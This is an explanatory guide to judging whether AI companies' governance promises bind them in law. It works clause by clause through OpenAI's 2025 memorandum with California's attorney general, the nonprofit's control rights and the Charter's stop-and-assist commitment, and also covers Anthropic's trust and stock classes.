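# Checking whether AI governance concessions are legally binding

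## The legal documents behind AI companies' promises

Companies that build advanced AI often announce limits on their own power. They promise that a nonprofit will oversee them, that safety will come before profit, or that they will follow a published safety policy. Each of these promises is a concession, whether or not any law enforces it. Its legal force depends on the document that contains it, which may be a company charter, a contract, an agreement with a regulator, a policy, or only a press release. That document may create a new duty, repeat or weaken an existing one, or create none.

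OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit, which had overseen a for-profit business since 2019. The company proposed a restructuring that would end this oversight, but changed its plan after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. On May 5, 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the nonprofit would "retain control" and would also be "a large shareholder" of a new for-profit company. The legal meaning of this concession took months to become clear.

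Neither phrase has a fixed legal meaning. Control could mean a majority of the votes, the right to pick directors, or a veto over a few listed decisions. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) reports that the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, observed that OpenAI had not specified whether OpenAI's nonprofit would hold a majority of the shares. When Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, asked OpenAI for comment, the company referred him back to its May 5 post.

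OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, gave the first specifics ten days after the announcement. The nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the new company's directors and could remove them at any time, and a sale or a change of mission would require its consent. These terms were still only planned, and OpenAI acknowledged that some details were open. They became part of a signed agreement with the state only on October 27, 2025, in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The nonprofit, the "large shareholder", ended up with 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft's roughly 27%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Its control comes from a special class of shares that carries the power to appoint directors, so anyone who checked only for a majority stake would have wrongly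 concluded that it lacked control.

To know what "retain control" meant, a reader needed to see the clause granting the power and the legal document containing it, and to know who can amend that document and who can go to court over a breach. Answering those questions takes some knowledge of company and charity law.

### Corporations and their stock

A corporation is a legal person, separate from its owners, that can hold property, sign contracts and go to court. Its founders create it by filing a certificate of incorporation, or charter, with a state. OpenAI and Anthropic both incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs their internal affairs even though their offices are in California.

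Under the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, a company's charter, or certificate of incorporation, must give its name, registered office, purpose and authorized stock. The purpose can be as broad as "any lawful act or activity", so a charter limits a company only where its drafters add an express limit. A concession can become part of the charter through optional clauses, which may restrict the powers of directors or stockholders or require a larger vote than the statute does. The "OpenAI Charter" is a 2018 statement of principles on OpenAI's website, not a certificate of incorporation.

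Bylaws rank below the charter and cover matters such as meetings, elections and committees. The stockholders elect a board of directors, which runs the company and chooses its chief executive. To amend the charter, the board normally proposes a change and holders of a majority of the votes approve it. The bylaws are easier to change because stockholders can do it by vote, and many charters let the board do it alone.

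Votes need not follow money. Under the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter, a company may issue classes of stock with full, limited or no voting power, as its charter provides. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document that the company filed before selling shares to the public, describes five classes:

- Class A, the stock on sale to the public, has one vote per share.
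- Class N, which mainly strategic business partners hold, has no vote except where the law demands one.
- Class F is a single share for the founders' company, with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters.
- Class T elects a majority of the directors.
- Class E gives employees a vote on a few limited matters.

Class F, T and E shares carry no right to any of the company's money. The letters have no standard meaning across companies. For example, holders of OpenAI's Class N stock appoint directors, while Anthropic's Class N stock has no vote.

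### Nonprofits and the officials who supervise them

A nonprofit corporation has no stockholders. Its directors must use its assets for the purpose in its charter, and if that purpose is charitable, the beneficiaries are some part of the public. OpenAI's nonprofit exists to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. A group that large cannot bring a lawsuit, so the law gives that role to a state official. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes Delaware's attorney general as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity".

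California divides the work differently, but its attorney general has a similar role. Under California Government Code section 12598, the attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and enforcing nonprofits' articles. The memorandum with OpenAI states that this supervision extends to nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California. The statute's term "public benefit corporation" means a kind of nonprofit in California law but a for-profit company in Delaware law.

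Few other people may sue. For a breach of charitable trust, California Corporations Code section 5142 allows a suit by the corporation itself, its officers and directors, a person with a property or contract interest in the assets, the attorney general, or a relator, who is someone the attorney general permits to sue in the state's place. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and early donor, asked to be a relator, but California's attorney general refused in April 2025, as OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025) informed the federal court. Musk pursued his own suit, and in May 2026 a jury in Oakland found that he had filed it after the three-year limit and did not reach the merits, Fortune (2026) reported. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* pointed out that the verdict therefore left open whether donors to a nonprofit AI lab have standing, the legal right to bring such a claim.

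That leaves a great deal to two public offices. An essay in ProMarket (2024), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, argued that state attorneys general are too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits. OpenAI's restructuring is a partial counterexample, since Delaware's attorney general's office reviewed it for more than a year and hired outside counsel and the investment bank Moelis. But a one-time review of a famous transaction is easier to staff than years of checking whether the company keeps its promises.

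### Public benefit corporations and purpose trusts

Delaware created the public benefit corporation, or PBC, in 2013. A PBC is a for-profit company with ordinary stockholders, but its charter must name a specific public benefit. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance that benefit against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain the difference. Directors of an ordinary company who distrust a buyer may still have to accept a very high bid, because they owe their duty to the stockholders. Directors of a PBC could also weigh the buyer's likely effect on the public.

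A duty to balance the mission against other interests is weaker than a duty to put the mission first. The operating agreement of OpenAI's earlier for-profit arm provided that the duty to the mission would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, told Frazier that the company's legally enforceable duty to put the public's interest over profits would lapse under the default version of the May 2025 plan. The October agreement with California met part of that objection, because the new company's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security questions. They still balance it against other interests on everything else. Members of the public have no right to sue when directors balance badly, since Delaware law allows only stockholders with a large enough holding to bring that claim.

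A trust outside the company can protect its mission. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for named beneficiaries. In a purpose trust, they hold it to advance a goal, and if the property is voting stock, they must vote it to advance that goal. ImpactAlpha's *Musk plays savior, Andreessen goes Marxist* recommends this arrangement for AI companies and cites the clothing company Patagonia as a model. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's board through its Class T stock. The trustees' powers depend on the trust agreement, which, unlike a charter, does not have to be filed with the state. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that as of October 7, 2026, Anthropic had published neither that agreement nor a related voting agreement.

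### How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are organized

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it added a "capped-profit" subsidiary, which limited investors' returns to a set multiple of their stake and reserved any surplus for the nonprofit. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation (PBC), the cap was removed, and the nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints every director of the PBC. Anthropic is a PBC without a nonprofit above it. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's trust can appoint and remove four of its seven directors, while the founders' votes control who fills the other three seats. Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on November 19, 2026. Google belongs to Alphabet, a traditional for-profit corporation (Lévesque, 2026, *Public Good or Private Gain?*). Google's AI division,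 Google DeepMind, also has a mission of benefiting humanity, but Alphabet has no PBC duty to balance profit against that mission and no trust or nonprofit that could enforce it.

### Ranking the instruments

Some instruments are much harder for a company to escape than others. They are listed below from hardest to easiest, based mainly on whether outsiders must agree to a change and whether they can sue.

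| Instrument | Who can change it | Who can sue on it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | Whoever has standing under it, often a state official |
| Court order | The court, or a higher court | The parties to the case |
| Agreement with a regulator | The regulator and the company together | The regulator or the company |
| Charter | The board and voting stockholders, plus any class with a veto | Stockholders; for a nonprofit, chiefly the attorney general |
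| Private contract | The parties together | The parties |
| Trust agreement | Whoever holds that power under its terms | Trustees, and others with rights under its terms or trust law |
| Published policy | The company alone | Usually nobody |
| Pledge, alone or with other companies | The company alone | Usually nobody |
| Press statement | The company alone | Usually nobody |

Usually nobody can enforce a company's published policy, but a regulator or an investor may have a claim if a statement was deceptive. A legislature can also pass a law that penalizes companies for breaking their published policies.

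A high-ranking legal source does not always bind a particular company tightly. The PBC statute applies only to companies that choose PBC status, and a company can give up that status by amending its charter. Until 2020 this took a two-thirds vote of the stockholders. Delaware's legislature then dropped that rule, and an ordinary amendment vote is now enough unless the charter requires a larger one.

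An agreement with a regulator avoids that weakness because the company cannot end it on its own. OpenAI's memorandum with California ends only if both sides consent in writing, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. But its terms apply only to the two parties, so a user, employee or rival who spots a breach can only complain to the attorney general, who may or may not act.

The middle of the table is the least settled part. A charter clause that needs a hostile stockholder's consent may outlast a contract between two friendly companies, and a trust agreement with strict amendment rules may outlast both. Private contracts are vulnerable when both sides want the same change. Fortune (2025) reported that, as OpenAI's restructuring closed, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud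 services. The public had no say in either term. A trust agreement can have a similar weakness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's arrangement as letting its founders and employees overrule its trust if they act together.

The same promise often appears in several documents, and the higher-ranking one prevails. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a published policy, chief executive Sam Altman or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, Stokel-Walker reports. Under the California memorandum, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the model meets the policy's risk thresholds. The company could rewrite the policy without changing the committee's power. The memorandum also provides for a contract between the Foundation and the OpenAI PBC that gives the committee an approval right over safety matters.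 The attorney general must receive a copy of the contract and of any material amendment.

The informal statements at the bottom of the table do not gain legal force by being displayed prominently. Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 stock market listing, but the words were not legally binding, ABC News notes. Roosevelt Forward's *Beyond Statements* contrasts easily reversed mission statements with the crowdfunding company Kickstarter, which amended its charter in 2015 to become a PBC and has kept that duty for a decade through changes of leadership. Frazier writes that courts in Delaware and California may consider outside evidence when they decide whether an organization has kept to its charter. A blog post can therefore help a judge interpret a charter clause, even though nobody can sue on the post itself.

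## How to check a concession clause by clause

One headline often covers several promises of different strength, so the check starts by splitting the headline into single claims and finding the instrument behind each. The October 2025 agreements on OpenAI's restructuring, California's memorandum of understanding and Delaware's statement of no objection, are good examples to practice on. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office had secured concessions to ensure that charitable assets serve their intended purpose and that "safety will be prioritized". He also announced "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California."

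Those are three claims, and each leads to a different part of the California Attorney General's memorandum:

- The claim about charitable assets rests on paragraph 6, under which the nonprofit's board "shall cause" the nonprofit to carry out its charitable purpose.
- The claim about safety rests mainly on paragraphs 8, 9 and 11, which cover directors' duties and the powers of the Safety and Security Committee.
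- The claim about California rests on paragraph 1 and on a notice rule in paragraph 19.

If no clause supports a claimed concession, the claim is only a press statement. In Paragraph 25 of the memorandum, the two sides agreed that it contains all their terms and that no other understanding binds them, so Bonta's announcement cannot add to OpenAI's obligations.

Where a statement appears in the document also affects whether it is binding. The memorandum opens with "whereas" paragraphs, or recitals, which set out background. According to one of them, OpenAI will keep increasing its hiring in California and expand its offices there. The numbered paragraphs after the words "It is therefore agreed" don't repeat the statement about hiring, so anyone who reported that OpenAI had promised California more jobs would be relying on a recital. A court may use a recital to interpret an unclear term, but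 a recital alone rarely creates a duty.

### Eight questions for each clause

Once a claim has a clause, the same eight questions apply to it.

1. Who promises? The parties to the memorandum are the attorney general and OpenAI's nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation. The OpenAI PBC is not a party, although many paragraphs describe what it will do. The Foundation has to answer for those paragraphs, since it signed and it appoints the PBC's directors.
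2. To whom? Usually only the person who received the promise can complain about a breach. Here that is the attorney general, acting for the people of California.
3. With what verb? "Shall" and "must" impose duties. "May" gives permission, and "intends" or "aims" describes a plan that the company can drop. "Will" is ambiguous: in a contract it normally makes a promise, while in a press release it may only be a forecast. The memorandum has "shall" for the duties of the Foundation's directors and "will" for most other terms. Because the list opens with "It is therefore agreed", a court would probably read both as promises.
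4. Over what scope? Single words can decide this. In paragraph 2, "sole" applies to the Foundation's power to appoint the PBC's directors but not to its power to remove them. Under paragraph 3 the nonprofit's mission will remain the same "as of the Recapitalization", which fixes it on one date and does not clearly rule out a later change.
5. With what exceptions? Common signals are "subject to", "reasonably", "to the extent" and "as needed".
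6. Who can amend or end it? Neither party can end the memorandum alone.
7. Who can enforce it, and where? Here it is the attorney general, in a California court.
8. What public evidence would show a breach? A company that moves its head office cannot hide the fact. Outsiders may never learn that a committee received too little information.

*The Concept of Legalization* (2000), by Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane and colleagues, grades international agreements such as treaties and declarations in a similar way, on three scales. Obligation is how strongly a rule legally binds someone. Precision is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires. Delegation is how much authority third parties, such as courts, have to interpret and apply it. Each can vary independently of the others. "Hard law" is strong on these scales, and "soft law" is weak on one or more of them.

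The scales also work well for company promises. A typical safety policy scores low on obligation and delegation even when it is very precise. A court can enforce the memorandum's terms, so they all score fairly high on delegation and differ mostly in precision. But the scales rate a text without comparing it to existing law, so a clause that repeats a statute word for word could score high on all three and still add nothing.

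### The baseline test and the four verdicts

A reader can find out whether a clause adds anything by comparing it with what the company was obliged to do before the concession and with what the law requires of any company in its position. The comparison has four possible results.

- New duty: the company must now do something that neither its earlier commitments nor the law required.
- Old duty restated: the clause repeats an obligation that already existed.
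- Weaker duty: the clause replaces an earlier obligation with one that is narrower, vaguer or harder to enforce.
- No duty: the company could do as it liked without breaching the clause.

Paragraph 6 restates an existing duty, since a charity's directors must pursue its charitable purpose with or without a memorandum. Paragraph 17 creates a new duty by requiring the PBC to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of lawyers and advocates that includes Page Hedley, notes that Delaware does not require PBCs to publish such reports.

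A clause can go beyond what the law requires without going beyond the company's earlier commitments. Paragraph 15 requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent. Delaware law does not require this of a PBC, but Not For Private Gain lists a majority-independent board among the features of OpenAI's earlier structure. The clause therefore kept an existing commitment that the law would have let OpenAI drop.

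The earlier obligation used for comparison has to be one that was in force, because a proposal binds nobody. OpenAI's December 2024 proposal would have left the nonprofit with no more control than a minority shareholder has, and almost any term looks like a gain beside it. Not For Private Gain focuses mainly on that comparison and calls the outcome a "substantial improvement". The group also compares the outcome with the 2019 to 2025 structure, which ranked the mission above profit in every decision. The new structure keeps that ranking only for safety and security decisions. Both comparisons are accurate, but the first measures how much the attorneys general achieved in negotiation, and the verdict depends on the second.

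### Paragraph 1: headquarters in California

Under paragraph 1, OpenAI "will maintain" its nonprofit headquarters and "have its PBC headquarters" in California. While OpenAI was seeking approval for its restructuring, its leaders discussed leaving the state if California put regulatory obstacles in the way, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. A spokesperson said there were no concrete plans to move.

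The scope is narrow. The memorandum doesn't define "headquarters", and the paragraph doesn't specify a number of staff or offices. It also describes OpenAI as "now able to expand its footprint in California" but doesn't require any expansion. Both entities could remain Delaware corporations without breaching it.

The exception is wide. All of paragraph 1 is "subject to the NFP [nonprofit] Board's ability to advance the mission" and to both boards' fiduciary duties under Delaware law. The Foundation's directors could leave if they concluded that staying hindered the mission. The PBC's directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests on matters other than safety, so they might cite taxes or the cost of regulation. Delaware courts usually defer to directors who make an informed decision in which they have no personal stake.

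The exception matters even though courts are reluctant to enforce contracts that would force directors to violate their duties. Companies still sign binding contracts, and a firm that abandons a ten-year lease owes its landlord money even if its directors had excellent reasons to leave. Without the exception, the attorney general could have argued that paragraph 1 binds OpenAI in the same way, but the exception gives OpenAI a defense.

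Paragraph 19 is firmer. It requires the Foundation to give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before consenting to move either headquarters out of California, with no exception for fiduciary duties. Under paragraph 20, a notice lacking material facts does not count as filed, and the attorney general may hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review it. The notice gives the state time to negotiate or go to court, but no express right to refuse the move.

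Comparing the two lists shows a possible gap. The notice rule applies when the Foundation is about to consent to a move, but paragraph 7 doesn't include moving the headquarters among the PBC's actions that need the Foundation's consent. The PBC might argue that it could move without asking the Foundation, in which case nothing would trigger the notice. The attorney general could reply that listing relocation in paragraph 19 makes sense only if the Foundation's consent is necessary. Unpublished agreements between the Foundation and the PBC may settle the point.

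OpenAI already had its headquarters in San Francisco, but by choice, and companies are generally free to move between states. Delaware's list of commitments contains nothing similar. The commitment to stay is therefore a new duty, but its exception is so wide that the duty to give notice may prove more useful. A breach would be easy to see, and as of September 2026 Not For Private Gain (2026) recorded that OpenAI was still in San Francisco. An accurate headline would say that OpenAI agreed to stay unless its directors' duties call for a move, and to notify the state before moving.

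### Paragraph 12: risks to teenagers

Paragraph 12 is a single sentence stating that OpenAI "will continue to undertake measures" to reduce the risks that its development and deployment of AI pose to "teens and others". The paragraph has no exceptions, and the attorney general can enforce it in court, so it scores as high on obligation and delegation as anything else in the memorandum.

The sentence's weakness is its lack of precision. It lists no measures and sets no standard or deadline for them. "Teens and others" covers everyone, so it gives a judge no particular group to examine. "Undertake" concerns effort, so a measure that fails to reduce a risk would still count.

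The word "continue" is the most likely to help the attorney general. If OpenAI removed one protection for young users and kept the rest, the state could argue that OpenAI had agreed not to fall below what it was doing in October 2025. OpenAI could answer that it was still undertaking measures, only different ones. The memorandum doesn't list the measures in place when the parties signed, so a judge would first have to reconstruct that list. Stopping all protective work would be a clear breach, but hardly anything short of that would be.

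A complete halt would very probably expose OpenAI to other claims anyway. Not For Private Gain reports that Florida's attorney general has sued the company, alleging that its measures to protect minors are inadequate. Florida is not a party to the memorandum, so its case has to rest on other law. Paragraph 12 restates an old duty and gives California a second way to take OpenAI to court, though the claim would be hard to prove.

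The group rates OpenAI "partially compliant" with this paragraph because the company has taken several steps that critics consider insufficient. The rating is fair as a judgment of those steps but doubtful as a legal finding, because the paragraph sets no level of protection that OpenAI could partly meet. A checkable version would have named a measure, such as a way of estimating users' ages, along with a start date and a published report on the results.

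### Paragraph 4: the OpenAI Charter

The third clause leads to OpenAI's most unusual promise. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI says it is concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that leaves no time for safety. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI writes, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project." Advocates call this the stop-and-assist commitment.

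Under paragraph 4 of the memorandum, the PBC "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission." Not For Private Gain reads this as a requirement to adopt the Charter, and concludes that OpenAI has renewed its stop-and-assist commitment. The two texts use different words for the company's relationship to the Charter.

| Text | Wording | What would breach it |
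|---|---|---|
| Operating agreement of the earlier for-profit arm | The Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit" | Putting profit ahead of the principles |
| California memorandum, paragraph 4 | The PBC "will publish" the Charter, which describes principles it "will use" | Taking the Charter down; perhaps also ignoring its principles |
| Delaware Department of Justice's announcement | The PBC "using the principles in" the Charter | Ignoring the principles |
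| Not For Private Gain's summary | The PBC must "adopt" the Charter | Ignoring the principles |

The argument for the narrow reading of California's text is grammatical. "Publish" is the main verb, and the rest of the sentence describes the document. That description also resembles the line under the title on the OpenAI web page, where the Charter "describes the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission." The drafters may have borrowed the line only to identify the document.

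Some evidence supports a broader reading of paragraph 4. The drafters changed "use" to "will use", which refers to future conduct, and it would be odd for two states to bargain for only a duty to keep a web page online. The Delaware Department of Justice listed the PBC's use of the principles among the commitments it had secured. Not For Private Gain notes that an attorney in that office told the Financial Times the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got". A judge who found the paragraph ambiguous might give weight to this evidence, although most of it comes from Delaware, and California's memorandum excludes understandings outside its text.

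Even on the broad reading, the PBC's certificate of incorporation does not contain the stop-and-assist commitment. Not For Private Gain concedes this and says the commitment would have to be in the certificate to bind the PBC legally. That is slightly overstated, since a contract with the Foundation could also bind the PBC, but no published contract does. The memorandum gives the attorney general a claim against the Foundation, which would then have to use its power over the PBC's board.

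Someone who got past all of this would still have to apply the promise itself, which does poorly on the eight questions. The Charter names no recipient who could demand performance. It defines AGI but not "value-aligned", "safety-conscious" or "comes close", and OpenAI would be the first to judge whether a rival met those descriptions. The company "will work out specifics in case-by-case agreements", so the form of the assistance is also open. The passage's only number, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, is heavily hedged as what a "typical triggering condition might be".

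That number could soon matter. Not For Private Gain cites a 2026 interview in which Sam Altman predicted that OpenAI would reach what he considers AGI, at least internally, before 2027. If rivals are even roughly level with OpenAI, one of them may already have a better-than-even chance within two years. The dispute would then be whether that rival was close to getting there first and whether it was value-aligned and safety-conscious, and a company in a commercial race has an obvious interest in answering no.

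OpenAI's later statements have added to the confusion. The five guiding principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) include democratization, resilience and adaptability, but not stop-and-assist. The nearest equivalent in the post is an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before proceeding. Euronews (2026) covered the post under a heading stating that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

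The documents do not support that heading. The new post neither mentions the Charter nor withdraws anything in it, and leaving a promise out of one document does not cancel it in another. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that the Charter was still on OpenAI's website with the stop-and-assist passage intact. Still, OpenAI now has two public lists of principles, and only the older one has any connection to the memorandum. Altman also promised to be transparent about when, how and why the principles change. Explaining how the new list relates to the Charter would be a simple way to keep that promise.

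Paragraph 4 contains more than one claim, and each needs its own verdict. The duty to publish the Charter is new but tiny, because OpenAI had already published it voluntarily for years. The duty to follow the Charter is weaker than before. The old operating agreement, quoted in a May 2025 letter by Not For Private Gain, ranked the Charter's principles above profit. On the narrow reading of paragraph 4, nothing remains of that ranking, and there is no duty to carry out stop-and-assist. On the broad reading, the PBC must use the principles, but the memorandum does not rank them above profit except where the separate safety duty applies.

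The choice of verb also changes how to test compliance. In its 2026 report, Not For Private Gain writes in the main text that the agreements require the PBC to "adopt" the Charter, but its compliance table lists a duty to publish, which the group marks as met because the page is still online. A test of adoption would need evidence of decisions, such as a board paper assessing which rivals might qualify. The group has asked OpenAI to describe its preparations in the PBC's first annual report.

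### Where the procedure breaks down

The eight questions assume that a reader can see the whole promise, but part of it is often in a document that outsiders have not read. Paragraph 9 defines the Safety and Security Committee's authority by reference to a resolution the nonprofit's board passed on September 15, 2024, but quotes only a fragment of that resolution. It also promises the committee an approval right "consistent with current practice", and outsiders do not know what that practice was. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to release the resolution in November 2025 and repeated the request in September 2026.

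In such a case, the checker should leave the verdict open and name the missing document. A verdict of "no duty" would be a mistake, because the unseen text may be strict. The state may be able to complete a check that the public cannot, because it has a copy of the contract that creates the approval right.

Undefined terms cause problems even in fully public documents. Under paragraph 8, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission on "safety and security issues", which include the committee's actions and decisions. The committee's job is to oversee safety and security, so each term is defined partly by the other. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained how broadly it interprets them. Paragraph 15 leaves whether a director has a compromising relationship to "the determination of the PBC Board", so the board interprets a rule that applies to itself.

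A third difficulty is a clause that refers to another document. Paragraph 4 covers the Charter "as published at" a web address, which could mean the text on the page when the parties signed or whatever the page says at any given time. Under the second reading, OpenAI could delete the stop-and-assist passage and still be publishing the Charter. Paragraph 19 would not require a warning to the attorney general, because it covers changes to the PBC's legal charter, not the OpenAI Charter. It therefore helps to save a dated copy of every linked page on the day of the concession.

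Finally, a clause can pass every test and still leave the remedy unclear. The memorandum lists its numbered terms under the heading "Representations", a word lawyers often use for statements of fact on which the other side relies. Paragraph 22 makes the attorney general's agreement not to object depend on those terms, and paragraph 28 reserves all his rights. He might therefore sue over a broken term, or argue that his non-objection no longer stands. The second option would mean challenging a completed transaction in which outside investors now hold shares. The memorandum sets no fine, so the more realistic request is for a court order requiring OpenAI to perform the term. A judge could easily order OpenAI to put the Charter back on its website, but an order enforcing paragraph 12 would be much harder to write.

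## What nonprofit control of OpenAI consists of

OpenAI's best-known concession, that its nonprofit would "retain control", covers several separate rights. The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove the directors of the OpenAI PBC, and it can withhold approval from a short list of corporate actions. Each right has its own clause and limits. Checking whether the nonprofit "retained" control also requires finding out what it could do before the restructuring.

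### Three stages of control

From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI's business belonged to a limited liability company (LLC). An LLC does not need a board of directors, and its owners can arrange its management almost as they like in a private contract. The nonprofit's directors had full control of the LLC, according to the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. The LLC warned investors that it would be wise to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation".

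In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that arrangement. A new PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would keep a significant shareholding but no control, and would hire its own staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Funding was part of the reason. Fried and Reiter write that the Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on replacing the LLC with a company with no cap on profits.

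The attorneys general of Delaware and California insisted that the nonprofit keep control. Comparisons by Not For Private Gain and by Fried and Reiter show that the October 2025 outcome lies between the two earlier arrangements.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's role | Managed the business | Shareholder without control | Appoints the board that manages the business |
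| Mission and profit | Mission first in every decision | At best, a balance | Mission alone on safety and security, a balance elsewhere |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a warrant for more shares |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right | No special right |

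Appointing a company's directors gives less control than managing the company directly. Suppose the Foundation wanted OpenAI to drop a profitable product for a reason unrelated to safety. Before the restructuring, its board could have ordered the LLC to drop it. Now the Foundation would have to persuade the PBC's directors or replace them, and the replacements could not simply take instructions because they would have their own duty to balance the mission against the stockholders' interests. Not For Private Gain calls the result "a significant downgrade" from the earlier structure.

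### What changed between May and October 2025

OpenAI announced on May 5, 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, and ten days later its lawyers explained to California's attorney general what that would mean. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, the article that made their letter public, pointed out that it settled a question Bloomberg had raised, whether the nonprofit could fire the PBC's directors. The signed terms differ from the letter on four points:

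- Removal: OpenAI had promised that the nonprofit could remove directors "at any time, for any reason". The Foundation did receive a removal power, but the PBC's charter gives the other stockholders a limited one too.
- Duration: The lawyers mentioned no end to the nonprofit's control. Under paragraph 2 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, it lasts "so long as" the Foundation holds its Class N stock.
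- Approvals: The lawyers described consent rights over "significant PBC decisions" and gave changes to the mission and a sale of the company as examples. The memorandum replaced that open category with a list of six actions.
- Directors' duties: The lawyers wrote that the PBC's directors would balance the mission against other interests. The signed terms oblige them to consider only the mission on safety and security issues.

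The last change strengthened the nonprofit's position, and the other three narrowed it or made its limits clearer. The other stockholders' power to remove directors is the easiest to miss. The lawyers' letter used "sole" only for appointments, so nothing in it was false. The memorandum doesn't mention the other stockholders' removal power either. That power is in Article V of the PBC's charter, dated October 28, 2025, the day after the memorandum. OpenAI's structure page states that the Foundation "can replace directors at any time", which is true but omits that investors can also remove some of them.

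The promise to keep the nonprofit in control also gave OpenAI an argument against paying it for that control. Had control passed to investors, the nonprofit would have had a strong claim to payment. A coalition of California nonprofits had asked the attorney general to have the charitable assets of OpenAI's nonprofit valued and transferred to independent charities. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the request was based on a change of control that would not happen. For the same reason, they dismissed Elon Musk's $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit as irrelevant.

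After the May announcement, SoftBank's finance chief said on an earnings call that from the company's perspective "nothing has really changed", Obsolete reported. A simple explanation is that SoftBank's condition concerned the profit cap, which the May plan still removed. The remark therefore isn't necessarily proof that the nonprofit's control was a formality.

### The power to appoint directors

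Fried and Reiter report that Article IV of the PBC's charter gives the Foundation a majority of the votes in director elections as long as it owns one Class N share, no matter how many shares other stockholders own.

The appointment power therefore does not depend on the Foundation's 26% stake, which consists of ordinary shares. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, an opinion article with a fellow campaigner, points out that the Foundation could sell all of these shares and still control the board. She presents this as a risk that investors should know about. It also protects the mission, because the Foundation will not lose control when the company issues new shares, as founders often do.

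New share issues have probably reduced the Foundation's stake. The 26% on OpenAI's structure page dates from the closing in October 2025. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, which included the new money. If all of that money bought new shares, everyone else's percentage shrank by about a seventh and the Foundation now holds 22.3%, as Not For Private Gain calculated. This would not change its power to appoint directors.

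The Foundation's directors must use their power to appoint and remove PBC directors to further the mission. The attorneys general can in principle intervene if the Foundation's directors appoint PBC directors who undermine the mission, or fail to remove them. To win in court, a state would have to show that the Foundation's directors had breached their duties, and showing that better candidates were available would not be enough.

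### The power to remove directors

The Foundation can remove a PBC director by a vote of its own board. The other stockholders need a two-thirds vote, and in any twelve months they can remove at most a third of the directors. In September 2026 the PBC had nine directors, so the limit was three a year.

How hard a two-thirds vote is to win depends on which shares count. Not For Private Gain describes the rule as two-thirds of the PBC's shareholders and argues that the Foundation's 26% makes it harder to remove a director the Foundation supports, which implies that the Foundation's shares count. If they do, removing a director over the Foundation's opposition would require the votes of about 90% of the other shares (66.7% of all shares out of the remaining 74%).

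Fried and Reiter describe a different rule, which requires two-thirds of the votes that the Foundation does *not* hold. Under that rule, the Foundation's stake would not affect the result.

| Foundation's stake | Share of other stockholders needed if the Foundation's shares count | Share needed if they don't count |
|---|---|---|
| 26% (October 2025) | 90.1% | 66.7% |
| 22.3% (after the March 2026 funding, if all shares were new) | 85.8% | 66.7% |
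| 0% (if it sold all its ordinary shares) | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Fried and Reiter's description is more specific, and they repeat it in three places, so 66.7% is the safer figure. Anyone quoting the 90% figure should first check the exact wording in Article V, section 3 of the charter. The table also assumes that each holder's share of the votes equals its share of ownership.

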